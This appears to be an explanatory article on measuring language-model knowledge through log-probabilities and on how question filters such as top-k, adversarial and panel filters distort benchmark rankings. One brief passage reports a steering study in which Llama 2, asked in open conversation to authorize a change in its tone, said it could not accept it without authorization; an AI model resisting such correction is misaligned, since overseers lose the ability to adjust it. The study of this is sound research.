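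Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, found a large effect on common sense about people. They wrote 175 items, each with two contexts, such as "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben", and two targets, such as "Aalok and Ben are friends" and "Aalok and Ben are enemies". For each target, the model had to show which context fits better. These are the accuracies of five models, where guessing gives 0.50:

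| Model | Choosing "1" or "2" | Rating from 1 to 5 | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| MPT 7B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| MPT 7B, chat version | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| MPT 30B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| MPT 30B, chat version | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

People received the same instructions and gave consistent answers under both prompts. MPT 7B picked the first context in 346 of 350 choices, so its score of 0.49 doesn't measure how well it understands friendship.

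Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, reached a similar result with sentence pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three seven-billion-parameter models, Falcon, MPT and Mistral. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave accuracies between 0.71 and 0.97. When they asked the models questions instead, Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing under any of the four prompts, and Mistral did well under some and badly under others.

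These models are all small and old. Recent models handle such prompts far better, so the weakness of the 2023 models is a poor guide to how much a prompt hides today. Still, the experiments show that a model can fail a question about a fact while its probabilities reflect that fact.

### Before and after fine-tuning or steering

Likelihood is especially useful for comparing two versions of one model, because a change in training often moves probabilities before it changes any answer. Pant and colleagues provide an example, although their task was writing Nepali in Latin script, not answering questions. Bits per byte distinguished their fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen2.5 3B, but the overlap between generated and reference text did not. Within the Llama family, Llama 3.1 8B, which tokenizes the references exactly as Llama 3.2 3B does, had 0.053 fewer bits per byte than the 3B model, an improvement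 of about 7%, but its overlap score was only 0.68 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The measures also gave different results for how much each model gained from fine-tuning. Before training, the three smaller models replied mostly in English, so their text had very low overlap scores, and the prompt used for this baseline determined which model seemed to improve most. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most (21.3 points) and Qwen the least (17.0) under one prompt, but under another Qwen gained the most (19.2) and Llama 3.1 8B the least (17.8). Bits per byte fell by 64% to 66% for every model under both prompts. However, nobody judged the quality of the replies, and part of Llama's advantage may come from predicting the uniform spelling of the reference texts.

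The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. Kauf and colleagues tested Mistral on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of the sentence probabilities from 0.82 to 0.73, but raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.84 when the prompt asked which sentence was more plausible. Evaluators who each used only one of these measures would therefore disagree about whether tuning had improved the model's ability to judge plausibility. Tuning may only have changed how the model uses what it had already learned.

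Activation steering changes a model's behavior without further training by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. The vector might be the difference between the model's activations on the prompts "Love" and "Hate". Pres, Ruis and colleagues argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) that evaluators should test such methods with likelihoods as well as text, because a large shift in likelihood may not show up in sampled replies.

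In one example, researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat to prefer immediate rewards and asked whether it would rather have a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it would prefer "the latter" and wait, but its probabilities showed an effect of steering that this answer hid. At the word that expressed the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them, so more than half of the probability was on shortsighted words. Without steering, none of the ten most probable words was shortsighted. Another sample from the steered model could easily have produced the opposite reply.

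For a fuller test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts from an earlier steering study and paired each with a reply that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. They then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each reply. One method, meant to make the model more truthful, raised the likelihood of truthful replies and lowered that of false ones by about the same amount. Steering toward immediate rewards lowered the likelihood of both kinds of reply. Separating these effects is useful because a developer who wants to reduce toxic text mainly needs the unwanted replies to become less likely. But GPT-4 wrote the replies, so they may not resemble the text Llama would generate.

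Likelihood also helps to check that steering leaves other abilities alone. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2 XL toward weddings. Its perplexity fell on sentences about weddings, and most of the tokens whose probability rose furthest were wedding words. The generated text showed the change just as clearly, with a success rate of over 90%, compared with about 2% without steering. To test the model's general knowledge, they used 29,774 sentences based on ConceptNet, the database behind CommonsenseQA, and checked how often the expected word was among the model's $K$ most probable tokens. Steering made a negligible difference. But like greedy text, which depends only on which token ranks first, this measure can miss large changes in probability. If $K$ is ten, a word that falls from second place to fifth doesn't change the result, even if it loses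 most of its probability.

### When generated answers show more

The opposite can also happen. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of training texts, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could produce for a problem and measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

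$$\frac{p_c}{p_c + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the probabilities of the $m$ wrong ones. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 0.5. With 12 million parameters, the models trained on random errors scored 0.316 and those trained on the false rule scored 0.458, so neither score shows a preference for correct solutions. Yet when the models wrote solutions to 500 test problems by greedy decoding, the models trained on random errors solved more of them, 46.7% compared with 31.7%.

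This can happen because of how the wrong solutions divide the probability. Each problem had 12 possible random errors on average. Suppose the correct solution's share is 0.32 and the 12 wrong ones split the remaining 0.68 equally, so each has about 0.06. The correct solution is then by far the most probable. With a single false rule, the correct solution might have a share of 0.46 and the wrong one 0.54, which makes the wrong one more probable. The model that gives the correct solution less probability is therefore the one that writes it. This arithmetic is only approximate because greedy decoding works token by token.

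Krestnikov treats the gap as a difference in behavior rather than as evidence that these models prefer the truth. Someone who needs solved problems would still be right to choose the models trained on random errors. Small models also assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, which lowers the share, so a slight preference for the truth could have gone unnoticed.

Written answers can also reveal that a change appears in only one format. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 to be more corrigible, meaning more likely to accept changes people make to it. When asked to authorize a change in its tone, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options, it chose "yes". When asked the same question with no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. Measuring only the probabilities of the letters would have suggested that the steering worked,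 even though the effect disappeared in open conversation.

In principle, the probabilities of all possible replies contain everything that sampling can reveal. A likelihood score uses only a few of them, usually those of one wording of the correct answer and a few distractors. It leaves out other correct wordings and any reasoning the model would write first.

### Does a higher probability mean more knowledge?

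Model A gives "cupboard" ten times the probability that model B does, but that doesn't mean it knows more about plates. It may use the word more often, perhaps because its training text contained more British English. Suppose that after the neutral prompt "Answer:", model A gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.001 and model B gives it 0.0001. The question then multiplies the word's probability by 200 in both models, so the whole tenfold difference was already there without the question.

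Several designs control for word frequency. A PMI score subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt from its log-probability after the question. Ivanova and colleagues compare the same target sentence after two different contexts, so the frequency of its words affects both scores equally. Hongler and colleagues suggest scoring a statement after "The following statement is true:" and after "The following statement is false:", and taking the difference. If one model still scores higher than another under such a control, word frequency is a much less likely explanation.

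Commonsense knowledge is also affected by what Kauf and colleagues call the reporter bias, which is that people write more about what is new or unusual than about what everybody knows. A sentence about keeping plates in an oven may appear in print more often than its truth would suggest, because the practice is unusual. A model can therefore get better at predicting text by learning what people mention, which only partly overlaps with what is true.

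A model can also give the gold answer more probability on missed questions just by being less confident overall. Suppose two models always rank the options in the same order, but one spreads its probability more evenly. That model gives the gold answer more probability on questions both get wrong and less on questions both get right. Comparing log-likelihoods only on the missed questions would therefore credit it with knowledge it doesn't have. Averaging over all the questions avoids this bias, and so does adjusting each model's temperature before the comparison. This can't explain the difference between models A and B, because their probabilities for the four distractors are identical.

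The choice of distractors affects the result too. If the plates question had used "garden" instead of "dishwasher", and both models gave it almost no probability, model A would pick "cupboard" and be right, while model B would pick "table" and be wrong. The two models would then differ in accuracy without any change in what either had learned. Krestnikov's experiments show how large the effect can be. In the largest of the four main model sizes, trained on random errors, the correct solution's share of the probability was 77.6% against the one wrong solution in the training text and 59.0% against all the possible wrong ones. In another experiment, models trained with one false rule preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs, and models trained with ten false rules did so in 90%, but the correct solution's share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Most of the apparent improvement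 came from splitting the false answers' probability among more answers.

It is also unclear which kind of knowledge a probability measures. Psychologists distinguish recall, such as coming up with a name, from recognition, such as picking it from a list. Cloze scoring is closer to recall, even though the evaluator supplies the answer, because it measures how likely the model is to produce that answer without being shown it. Letter scoring and questions such as "Is this correct?" are nearer to recognition. Model B's 0.02 is therefore evidence that it seldom comes up with "cupboard", but it might still pick the word from a list as reliably as model A does.

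Differences in probability can matter to people who use a chatbot, even though they see only text. Many systems sample their answers, so two models with the same most likely wrong answer can give the right one at different rates. At a temperature of 1, model A, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.20, would produce it about 200 times in a thousand, and model B, at 0.02, about 20 times. People also ask models to judge answers, and a model may recognize a fact that it can't produce. For a developer, a rise from 0.02 to 0.20 may be an early sign that a change in training is working, although the right answer may never become the most likely one.

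None of this helps someone who asks only open questions of a system that always decodes greedily, because models A and B are equally wrong about the plates in that case.

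## Filtering questions by the model's own top-k ranking

Some evaluators use the model's own ranking of the candidate answers to drop questions before computing a score. A top-k filter keeps a question only if the gold answer is among the model's $k$ highest-scored candidates. With $k = 3$ and the five options of the plates question, the filter keeps the question for model A, which ranks "cupboard" second, and drops it for model B, which ranks "cupboard" fourth. Model B's average then leaves out one of its worst answers.

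An evaluator who compares log-likelihoods may want to drop the questions a model can't answer, because a gold answer with a probability near zero adds a log loss so large that it can outweigh dozens of other questions. A researcher who studies whether further training erases facts needs facts that the model knew before that training. Both are good reasons to filter, but the results can mislead when people treat the score on the kept questions as a score on the whole benchmark, or when each model keeps a different set.

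### Options, vocabulary and API lists

How strict a filter is depends on the list of candidates as well as on $k$. A model that guesses at random passes a top-3 filter among five options 60% of the time. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it passes a top-10 filter once in 5,000 questions. Passing the vocabulary filter is therefore much stronger evidence that the model associates the answer with the question, but this filter also rejects good answers with unusual wording. If it checks only the first token, it can't distinguish "kitchen cupboard" from "kitchen sink".

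Companies that sell access to a model through an API, a connection for other programs, often return only the 20 or so most probable tokens at each position. An evaluator who skips the questions whose gold token is missing from that list has applied a top-20 filter, perhaps without noticing. The three lists treat the plates question differently:

| Filter | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 of the five options | keeps it (2nd) | drops it (4th) |
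| Top 10 of the vocabulary | keeps it (2nd) | may drop it (4th to 29th) |
| Top 20 tokens from an API | keeps it (2nd) | may drop it (4th to 29th) |

### Accuracy on the kept questions

A model that ranks the gold answer first also ranks it among the top $k$, so the filter never removes a correct answer. It removes only wrong ones. Leaving ties aside, the accuracy on the kept questions is

$$\text{Accuracy}_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{\text{Hits@}k}$$

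where Hits@$k$ is the share of questions that pass the filter. This division can reverse the order of two models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer ranked first | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Gold answer in the top three | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the kept questions | 75% | 80% |

The first model is better on both measures in the upper rows, but it scores lower than the second after filtering. It has 20 near misses, questions on which it ranks the gold answer second or third, and all of them count against it. The second model has only ten, because on most of its errors it ranks the gold answer so low that the filter removes the question.

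The filtered score can also rise during training when the model gets worse, or fall when it improves. If the first model's near misses slipped to fourth place, its filtered accuracy would rise to 100%. If ten more of its gold answers moved from fifth place to second, its filtered accuracy would fall to 67%.

Log loss has the same problem. Suppose models A and B each have a raw log loss of 0.5 on nine other questions, all of which pass the filter. Over all ten questions, model A averages 0.61 and model B averages 0.84. The top-3 filter removes the plates question for model B but not for model A. Model B then averages 0.50 and looks better than model A, which still averages 0.61.

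### Reciprocal rank with a floor

On the kept questions, the gold answer ranks at least $k$-th, so its reciprocal rank is at least $1/k$. With five options and $k = 3$, the lowest possible value rises from 0.2 to 0.333. The average for a model that guesses rises too, because the gold answer is equally likely to be in each of the first three places:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13\right) \approx 0.611$$

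A filtered mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 is worse than guessing, even though it is well above the unfiltered chance level of 0.457. Filtering also raises chance accuracy, from 20% to 33% on the kept questions.

Filtering raises the score far more when the model ranks the whole vocabulary. A model that ranks 50,000 tokens at random has a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.0002, but its average is 0.29 on the few questions that pass a top-10 filter.

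### One model's correct answers as the test

So far, each model has filtered its own questions. An evaluator can also filter with one model and then test several models on the same set, which at least gives them the same questions. But this helps the model that did the filtering. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 45 of those are the same:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
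|---|---|---|
| First model right | 45 | 15 |
| First model wrong | 15 | 25 |

If the evaluator keeps the 60 questions that the first model got right, the first model scores 100% and the second scores 75%. Filtering with the second model reverses the scores. The two models are equally accurate, and the 25-point gap comes entirely from the choice of filter.

### Scores that don't add up

When a filter drops whole questions, an evaluator can rebuild the full average from the kept and dropped parts. If $h$ is the share of questions kept, then for any metric that averages over questions,

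$$\text{score}_{\text{all}} = h \cdot \text{score}_{\text{kept}} + (1-h) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{dropped}}$$

The dropped questions add nothing to accuracy, so accuracy on the full set is the accuracy on the kept questions multiplied by Hits@$k$. In the example above, 75% of 80% is 60%.

This does not work when the evaluator shortens each question's candidate list. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that the average reciprocal ranks on two parts of a candidate list do not determine the average on the whole list, and that the same holds for Hits@$k$. The proof uses a small example, which can be read as a gold answer ranked once against three listed options and once against three other words. Each pair in the table gives the number of options and the number of other words that score above the gold answer.

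| | Question 1 | Question 2 | MRR, options | MRR, other words | MRR, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model D | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Model E | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Models C and D have the same averages on both parts of the list, and model E has worse averages on both. Yet on the full list, E beats C and loses to D. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a model's average reciprocal rank in the vocabulary from its average rank for the gold answer among the options, even with a second average for the unlisted words. Saving the counts for each question solves the problem, because those do add up.

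Li also gives a real example from a standard test in which models complete facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, by ranking 41,105 entries. The test leaves out another 71,094 entries that would fit the task. Li trained models on the larger set and then ranked each correct entry against both the short list and the full one. On the short list, a model called DistMult beat one called ConvE in the average share of candidates ranked below the correct entry. On the full list, ConvE led on that measure, though DistMult stayed ahead in mean reciprocal rank. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models.

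### Benchmarks that keep what a model gets wrong

Benchmark builders often filter in the other direction, making an old test harder by removing the questions that a chosen model, the adversary, answers easily. This puts the adversary, rather than the other models, at a disadvantage.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 adversaries, including BERT and RoBERTa, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Two of their four datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, test common sense, and the other two test whether one sentence follows from another. For each adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the training questions. They removed the test questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this until few more questions were being removed. In most cases the first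 round removed more than half of the test questions. They then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

Stronger adversaries left harder questions for every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. On the two commonsense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their order was not consistent.

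Part of this instability is noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places, as Phang and colleagues point out. But when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, all but the weakest models fell several places and none rose, which noise can't explain.

The filter also selected questions that people disagree about. Five people had labeled each question in the two sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the questions that remained when the adversary was stronger. Such questions may be hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

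Keeping only the questions a model misses would probably cause the same problem in CommonsenseQA. In the sample that Palta and colleagues studied, people's plausibility ratings contradicted the gold answer on roughly three in five of the questions GPT-4 missed.

### Panels of models

Some newer benchmarks filter questions with a panel of models instead of one adversary. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of a panel can solve. Li shows that under rules like these, a panel member's vote can never raise its own score, as long as the evaluator scores the same answers that determined the vote.

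The argument compares two panels that are the same except for one seat, which goes either to model $m$ or to an outside model. The seat matters only when the other members' votes leave a question on the borderline. If $m$ holds the seat, a borderline question stays when $m$ fails it and goes when $m$ solves it. Let $e$ be the number of questions that stay only if $m$ votes, and $l$ the number that stay only if the outsider votes. Model $m$ fails all of the first group and solves all of the second. Giving the seat to the outsider therefore changes the score of $m$ by

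$$\frac{e\,\bar{y} + l\,(1 - \bar{y})}{|H|} \ge 0$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the accuracy of $m$ on the questions kept with the outsider in the seat, and $|H|$ is the number kept with $m$ in it. Suppose the outsider's panel keeps 100 questions and $m$ solves 40 of them. With $m$ in the seat, five questions it solves disappear and five that it fails replace them, so its score is 35% instead of 40%.

Li measured the effect by drawing random panels from published results. On BigCodeBench, a member's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points in a panel of eight and by 0.39 in a panel of 96. On MMLU, with MMLU-Pro's rule, it lowered the score by 6.48 points in a panel of eight and by 1.03 in a panel of 64.

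Models related to the panel's members can also score lower, even if they did not vote. Li compared panels of eight models that included four from one family with panels that included only one from that family. On BigCodeBench, the family's other models scored 0.66 points lower with the four-member panels, relative to similar models from unaffected families. This difference is small, but adjacent models in a ranking can be separated by as little.

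The results for the real MMLU-Pro are less clear. The panel's votes are not public, so Li matched the text of MMLU-Pro's questions to the original MMLU and found that it had retained 6,580 of the original 14,042. The five of the eight panel models with archived results lost, on average, 1.68 points more on the retained questions than other models of similar overall accuracy. Individual results ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama 2 13B to a gain of 1.06 for Yi 6B. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options, the estimated loss was 1.57 points. But about 14% of same-sized groups of other models had a loss at least that large, so this result could easily be unrelated to the panel.

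Li also checked whether the retained questions changed the models' ranking. Among the five panel models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of 2,775 pairs swapped places, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of the same size. Most of the swaps involved weak models. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on the full MMLU scored between 24% and 27% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, seven of 595 pairs swapped, which is within the range for random sets.

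When Li added 79 models derived from the panel members, 36 reversals were too large to be chance. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2 7B or 13B, and the Llama 2 family had held four of the panel's eight votes. This is consistent with a panel effect but doesn't prove one, because MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after the filter had run, and Li can't separate the effects of the two steps.

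### Known-fact filters

Research on knowledge editing needs the opposite filter, which keeps only the facts that the model already states correctly. Editing methods change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, for example that Apple developed Chrome, and leave its other knowledge alone. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) applied this filter to the CounterFact dataset before testing such a method in *SUIT*. Without it, they would have mixed two tasks, correcting a fact and teaching a new one. They also could not have measured whether an edit damaged other facts, because they would not have known which ones the model got right beforehand.

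They could not apply the same filter to the question dataset zsRE. Only 144 of its 19,086 items (less than 1%) passed for Llama 3 8B. The filter required the model to write the gold answer word for word, both to the question and to prompts about other facts that the edit should not change. In effect, it was a top-1 filter over the whole vocabulary, applied to each token in turn.

Park and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the form of the answers. The model's first word was "the" 4,902 times, "a" 445 times and "he" 388 times, so the filter rejected those replies at the first token. For example, when a model is asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, it may reply in a full sentence, while the gold answer is only "Beijing Nanyuan Airport".

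Missing knowledge must account for some of the loss as well. In Park and colleagues' example, the full sentence names Beijing Capital International Airport, which would be wrong in any format. A strict filter doesn't separate missing knowledge from mismatched wording, so the 144 questions that pass are a sample of those whose short answers happen to match the dataset's wording, not a count of what the model knows. For zsRE, Park and colleagues dropped the filter and used the model's own reply before editing as the reference, checking whether its first one to four tokens stayed the same after the edit.

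A filter based on the model's written answers also removes facts that the model can recognize but doesn't produce, the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Researchers who use such a filter should say that they are studying the facts a model states.

### Tokens missing from an API

Evaluators who depend on an API have to decide what to do when an answer is missing from the API's list of most probable tokens. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had models score answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 5, and read the probability of each digit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens. When a digit was missing, the researchers gave it a probability of $10^{-5}$ (a log-probability of -11.5). They did this for fewer than 0.5% of the samples, and replacing -11.5 with -9 or -15 made no measurable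 difference to their results.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, used language models to imitate survey answers from people in 59 countries. They also took the top 20 first tokens, kept the letters of valid options and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. If a letter was missing from the top 20, they estimated its probability from the probability not assigned to those 20 tokens, up to a cap.

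Both fixes are reasonable for lettered or numbered answers, because a model that follows the instruction puts nearly all its probability on a few symbols. Other uses need more care. Kumar and colleagues fed the log-probabilities into a statistical model that isn't very sensitive to the exact value of a tiny probability, but that value matters when computing an average log loss.

A token missing from the returned list can't be more probable than the last token on the list, or than the total probability the list leaves over. Suppose the list ends at the 20th token, which has a probability of 0.004. The log loss for a missing gold answer is then at least 5.5, while the $10^{-5}$ rule makes it 11.5. If the gold answer is missing on 5% of the questions, choosing one value over the other changes the average log loss by 0.30. An evaluator can report both averages and the share of questions affected,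 rather than dropping those questions, which would hide the model's worst answers.

### Filters that barely change the ranking

Some filters do not distort the results. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that shrinks a benchmark by removing questions that add little information. It removes a question if seven open models from different organizations all answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8, then puts back a random tenth of these. It also removes questions that all seven can answer from the options alone and thins out groups of near-identical questions.

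This filtering cut the CommonsenseQA validation set by 34.3%, from 1,221 questions to 802. Scores fell, from 88.5% to 84.5% for the best model, but the ranking barely changed. The researchers compared the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and -1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.965 for CommonsenseQA, 0.951 for ARC and 0.978 for MMLU. A tau of 0.965 means that about seven of the 406 pairs of models changed order.

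Arithmetic explains most of this stability. If two models both got $c$ of the removed questions right, each loses $c$ correct answers and the test loses $c$ questions:

$$\frac{R_1 - c}{N - c} \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{R_2 - c}{N - c}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the numbers of correct answers and $N$ is the number of questions. Removing questions that both models got right can't change their order, but it widens the gap. For example, removing 30 such questions turns scores of 60 and 55 out of 100 into 42.9% and 35.7%. A top-k filter instead removes questions that the model got wrong, and these often differ between models.

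Filtering can still change the order of models outside the seven, because a model that misses an "easy" question benefits when that question is removed. On ARC, Qwen 7B led Gemma 7B by 2.6 points before filtering and trailed it by 1.3 afterwards, and neither was among the seven. On CommonsenseQA, the method also offers little beyond a shorter test. The correlation between accuracy and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, was 0.666 for the full set and 0.660 for the filtered one.

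Li found similar stability in three smaller versions of programming benchmarks, including BigCodeBench-Hard. No more pairs swapped places than would in random subsets of the same size, and none of the reversals was clearly real.

### Better filters

The simplest protection is to report the filtered score alongside the score on all questions and the share of questions kept. If one model scores 75% on the 80% of questions kept and another scores 80% on the 50% kept, a reader can work out that the first model answered more questions correctly. For reciprocal rank and log loss, the reader also needs the average on the dropped questions.

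The evaluator should then score every model on the same kept questions. In the example with 45 shared answers, keeping the 75 questions that at least one model got right gives both models 80%, which preserves the tie. This set depends on which models are included, so the evaluator has to fix the list of questions before adding other models. Keeping only the questions that every model passes is riskier, because one weak model's failures can eliminate most of the benchmark.

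The filter can also use the content of the questions instead of the tested models' answers. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed the perplexity of answers to MMLU questions. That perplexity means little if a question makes no sense without its options, so they gave GPT-5 each question with its options and correct answer, and asked whether a sufficiently intelligent being would have a reasonable chance of giving that answer without seeing the options. They instructed GPT-5 to reject "Which of the following is true?" but accept a question whose one fixed answer can be worded in several ways.

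This kind of filter suits cloze scoring, where the model doesn't see the options either. It would remove the CommonsenseQA question whose gold answer is "grow shorter". GPT-5's judgments may be biased, but those biases are much less related to which questions a particular tested model gets right. Filtering with a model from a different family than the tested model is safer. Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-5, but they did test its successor, GPT-5.1.

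When a study requires a model to filter its own questions, the evaluator can select questions with one prompt and score the model with another. This removes the part of the model's advantage that comes from luck. Suppose two equally good models are certain of the same 40 questions out of 100, have an even chance on another 40, and always miss the last 20. Each gets about 60 right. If the evaluator keeps only the 60 questions the first model got right, that model scores 100%, while the second gets the 40 certain ones and about half of the other 20 kept questions, or about 83%. If the evaluator asks the first model those 60 questions again with a different prompt, and its luck is independent of its luck on the first prompt, it also scores about 83%.

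In reality the luck is not independent, because a model that fails a question under one prompt is more likely to fail it under another. Li measured this on BigCodeBench, which has two versions of the instructions for every task. When panels of eight voted with one version and Li scored the members on the other, the loss from voting fell by about 70%, from 4.05 points to 1.24. Choosing the questions with an outside model removes the model's own vote, although Li's results for related models suggest that the outside model should come from a different family.

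For benchmarks that already have a model-based filter, Li recommends that builders publish the panel's members and their families, the exact rule (including how it treats ties), and every member's result on every question. Anyone who reports a comparison should say which of the compared models, or others from their families, were on the panel. Phang and colleagues advise builders not to use the adversary itself to measure how hard the new test is. They also consider filtering with several adversaries at once, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly. This would not fix the surplus of questions that people disagree about, because that surplus appeared with every adversary.

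### When a filter is justified

A filter is legitimate when the claim is only about the kept questions. Park and colleagues ask whether an editing method can replace facts that a model states, so facts the model doesn't state are irrelevant. On CounterFact, their method preserved 74.2% of the unedited facts in Llama 3 8B, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit, a strong rival. The filter can't have caused that gap, because every method started from the same model and so faced the same facts.

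Comparing results across models is less reliable because the filter kept different facts for Llama 3 and GPT-J. Their results under the same method, 74.2% for Llama 3 and 67.7% for GPT-J, therefore don't show which model retains its knowledge better. That comparison would need to use only the facts that passed the filter for both models.

Some loss after an edit may also have nothing to do with the edit. Even an unedited model that stated a fact once may fail to state it when an evaluator rewords the question. Running the unedited model on the second wording shows how much loss to expect without the edit.

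Accuracy divided by Hits@3 can be useful on its own if it is labeled accurately. It measures how often a model ranks the gold answer first when that answer is in its top three. A developer might use it to check whether a model's errors are mostly near misses, which better prompts or further training might turn into correct answers. In the example with the reversed ranking, the ratios are 75% and 80%, so the second model is slightly better by this measure, even though it answers 20 fewer questions correctly.
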